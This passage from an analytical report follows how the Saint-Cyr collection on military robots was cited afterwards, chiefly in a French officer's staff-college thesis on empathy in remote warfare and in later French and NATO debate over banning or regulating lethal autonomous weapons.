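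The decision makes the change in Germain's title a real possibility, but it does not yet change the law. It also goes partly against Jeangène Vilmer's forecast that states would not negotiate a new protocol until experience had shown whether robots caused more or less unnecessary suffering than soldiers. Governments have agreed to draft rules without settling that question, though the result may not be a protocol. Even a binding treaty would apply only to the states that joined it, and Jeangène Vilmer thought the greatest threat probably came from armed groups outside any such agreement. Inspectors would also struggle to check compliance, since the same robot might need a person's approval to fire in one software mode and not in another.

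## Who used the book, and what did its editors do next?

In January 2014, Gott announced "Robots on the Battlefield" for its publisher, the US Army's Combat Studies Institute, and promised that the book's conclusions and predictions would "challenge common assumptions about the character of war in the near future". This description fits the introduction poorly, since Danet and Hanon argued there that the basic characteristics of war had stayed the same. The book's entry in HAL, a French open archive for research, repeats the announcement almost word for word, so it is not an independent assessment.

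No independent review has turned up online, although a military journal may have printed one. The only known citations are in two student papers by officers at Fort Leavenworth.

### A thesis on humanity in remote warfare

Krier, a French lieutenant colonel, used the book much more extensively. He was studying at the US Army Command and General Staff College when it came out, and the college accepted his thesis five months later, on 13 June 2014.

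He traced the thesis to a night in Afghanistan in 2009, when he was crew chief of a medical evacuation helicopter. While he was picking up a wounded girl and her family, another helicopter fired on insurgents, some of them related to the girl, to protect the landing zone. Through night-vision goggles he saw the fear on her father's face, and he wondered whether the enemy thought of the helicopter crews as ghosts or robots.

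The thesis is about how French and American soldiers can keep a sense of humanity towards their enemies while fighting from ever greater distances, and how military education can help. Its title contrasts Ares, the Greek god who enjoyed bloodshed, with Athena, who used violence wisely. An army that followed Athena would study the ethical consequences of a new weapon before fielding it, instead of dealing with them afterwards as a follower of Ares would.

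Krier relied in particular on the Saint-Cyr collection, whose army perspective suited his subject, and on a 2012 report by the French company Securymind on relations between people and robots. The report gave him most of his material on how screens and sensors affect the people who use them.

Krier cited the Saint-Cyr book's introduction and all five of the chapters whose authors are known, but only in his opening chapter and literature review. In the chapter analysing his own survey, he cited none of them and drew instead on *Killing Without Heart*, a book on robotic warfare by the American lieutenant colonel Shane Riza. He therefore used the Saint-Cyr book more for vocabulary and background than for evidence.

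### What the officers answered

Krier sent a 14-question online questionnaire to about 322 officers, mostly majors, in two classes at the staff college, and kept it open for a week. By his count, 43 Army officers and 15 Air Force officers replied, although his breakdown by specialty adds up to 45 from the Army. Either way, fewer than one in five responded. He excluded the Air Force answers because there were so few, so the results cover only about 45 officers, all from the American Army.

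A third of these officers had directly killed an enemy from a remote position using sensors or screens, and half had at least ordered such an attack.

The most direct question was whether seeing the enemy through sensors and screens changed the officers' empathy. A third said their empathy had decreased, while 60 per cent noticed no change. Krier concluded that the new way of fighting could dehumanize soldiers. The answers support that as a possibility, but only about 15 people reported a decrease. The officers were also judging themselves, and someone who has gradually lost empathy may not notice.

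Another question followed up a 2013 remark by Prince Harry, who compared his job as an Apache helicopter gunner to playing a video game. Most respondents thought games and simulation strengthened soldiers' sense of virtual reality when they faced an enemy. The officers were giving their beliefs about soldiers in general, which is weaker evidence than a measured change in behaviour. Krier reported that other Apache pilots had experienced their attacks as violent and bloody, and that the video recordings kept them personally involved.

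The answers on distance are harder to interpret. Krier wrote that they confirmed Dave Grossman's conclusion that distance makes killing easier, but the officers disagreed about whether improvements in remote weapons eased the decision to kill. Confirming Grossman's conclusion would also require evidence of how soldiers behave at different ranges, which a small opinion survey could not provide.

The officers agreed more on how to understand an enemy. A large majority shared the strategist Colin Gray's view that an enemy is more than a set of targets, and they thought the best way to learn about one was to be in the same area of operations. They also thought that watching live combat footage in headquarters accustomed them to violence. Some soldiers called the walls of screens "death TV", and Krier recommended showing only the images a headquarters needed.

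Even so, they regarded armed drones and lethal robots as a Western advantage, worth the money if the weapons saved friendly soldiers, and did not expect ground robots to damage the warrior ethos. A slight majority seemed to accept the existing use of armed drones for targeted killing, even without specific international rules. They disagreed about whether ethical limits should come from international bodies or from the country using the weapons.

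### Distance, retaliation and training

The thesis includes a good objection to its own premise. Krier sent written questions to Royal and to Colonel Marc de Fritsch, a French officer who had written about war. De Fritsch asked why people worry more about drone pilots than about a submarine commander who launches a cruise missile from 1,000 kilometres away. The answer was that the drone pilot sees the target, which is also probably the best way to limit harm to bystanders. But de Fritsch thought that empathy came from enduring the same conditions as an enemy close enough to touch, and that without this closeness only "death technicians" remain.

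Krier found a possible example of the value of closeness in the 2011 war in Libya. By his account, British Apache crews attacked only targets that others had selected. French helicopter crews searched an area themselves and fought at short range, which let them destroy vehicles after the people inside had fled. Krier is a French officer whose comparison favors the French, and he gives no figures for either side.

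He also feared retaliation, arguing, as Riza had, that enemies who cannot reach Western soldiers may attack civilians in Western countries instead. This is plausible as one motive among several, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since the attacks of September 2001 came before the United States first fired missiles from a drone in combat.

Most respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that the staff college's ethical training had prepared them for robots on the battlefield. Krier thought this was partly because the curriculum hardly covered the subject. The French war college did little more, offering a single lecture by Royal on targeted killing.

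He proposed adding one or two classes on robots to the ethics and leadership courses, with the US Air Force's experience of armed drones as a case study. He also suggested that a group of students could choose readings and write essays for the rest of the college. He wanted this done before the robots arrived, because the law on a weapon usually develops only after an army has it.

He suggested using the robots first to defend bases, then in combat units if they worked well. This seems cautious, though a defensive robot could still shoot a harmless visitor, such as a plumber at a depot gate.

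Krier acknowledged that he had used mainly French studies and had not met American specialists, although he lived among them at Fort Leavenworth. He wanted someone to repeat the survey with another class, with senior sergeants, and in French military schools.

The thesis is weak evidence of the book's influence, because its author was among the people most likely to come across the book. He had graduated from Saint-Cyr, was studying at the base where CSI published the book, and knew enough about one contributor's work to interview him.

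### One definition in an American paper

The second citation is slightly better evidence because it comes from an American with no evident connection to Saint-Cyr. McCafferty, a US Army major at the School of Advanced Military Studies, also at Fort Leavenworth, argued in *Military Robots* (2016) that robots were about to change warfare as aircraft had in the Second World War.

McCafferty quoted the same definition of a military robot that Krier had borrowed, but used a looser one that includes any remotely piloted or partly autonomous vehicle. That was sensible, since people steer both of the paper's main examples, the Predator drone and the Talon bomb-disposal robot. The paper makes no other visible use of the book.

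The lack of further citations is surprising, because the paper's subject overlaps with the book's. McCafferty held that aircraft became decisive when they could do what theorists had predicted, when the public and the armed forces accepted them, and when factories could build enough of them. The paper concluded that robots had reached the same point. Malis's chapter on robots and revolutions in military affairs would have been an obvious one to cite, either to support this argument or to dispute it.

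McCafferty also noted that the US Army still had no doctrine dedicated to military robots, a gap Krier had complained of two years earlier. By 2016, the book had not led the Army to write such doctrine.

### From "robolution" to a ban

The editors next took up the narrower, more political question of whether to ban drones and "killer robots". Danet, Doaré and de Boisboissel all contributed to a French collection on the subject, which the university press in Rennes published in 2015, a year after the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons began. Danet presents the collection in *Drones et « killer robots »*, a page on the French defence website Theatrum Belli.

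Danet's view of the technology had hardly changed since the 2014 introduction. He classed the robots in use as remotely controlled machines descended from those of the Second World War. He expected this to remain true for some time and concluded that lawmakers did not need to hurry. The forecast has held up fairly well for ground robots, since many of those in Ukraine are still remotely controlled.

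Danet was much blunter about the law, calling the fear of a "legal vacuum" inept, whereas Krier had found one. Danet compared robots with cars. The articles on liability in the French Civil Code are older than the car, but judges applied them to road accidents without difficulty. However, France passed a special law on compensation for road accidents in 1985, which suggests that old rules can cover a new machine and still need additions.

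According to Theatrum Belli, the collection included the case for a ban, which Jean-Marie Fardeau made for Human Rights Watch. Two chapters opposed a ban. Éric Pomès argued that existing rules were enough to prevent and punish abuses. Danet argued that a ban would have little practical effect, partly because nobody could define autonomy precisely. He pointed out that in philosophy and law, autonomy means the human ability to act according to self-chosen rules.

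But a ban does not need such a demanding definition, since a machine can select and attack targets without having anything like free will.

Danet also insisted that a rule is worthless if it obviously will not affect behaviour. He therefore wanted the debate to focus on the American policy of targeted killing, since banning armed drones would only change how it was carried out. His test is fair, but existing law does not clearly pass it either, because it had not stopped the killings he criticized.

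Other contributors looked for practical measures short of a ban. Alexandre Mayol and Julie David proposed registering robots and recording how each one was made, so that investigators could determine who was responsible for an accident. Dominique Lambert, Thierry Pichevin and George Lucas wanted designers to build ethical principles into the machines. The collection also covered police robots, which raised questions about privacy and personal data that matter less on a battlefield.

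Work on autonomy continued with a CREC volume on autonomy and lethality in 2018 and a paper by de Boisboissel on infantry behaviour in 2022. Danet and de Boisboissel were members of the NATO group behind Hlaváč and Reinštein's 2018 report. Their membership shows that NATO valued their expertise, but it is not evidence that the group used the book. The literature search in the report's annex dates from 2012, two years before the book came out.

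One chapter of the NATO report describes lethal autonomy as a "programming mode" and covers its military justification, the rules of engagement and the conditions for safety. On this view, autonomy is a setting that an army chooses for a particular task, which avoids some of Danet's difficulty with defining an autonomous machine. The chapter has no named author, so the idea may not have come from the French members.

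An annex lists possible jobs for robots in NATO's missions, including clearing mines, evacuating the wounded and preparing graves. For controlling movement at peacekeeping checkpoints, it suggests surveillance, automatic target recognition, detention and "engagement", the military term for attacking a target. The entry does not specify whether a person would have to approve an attack.
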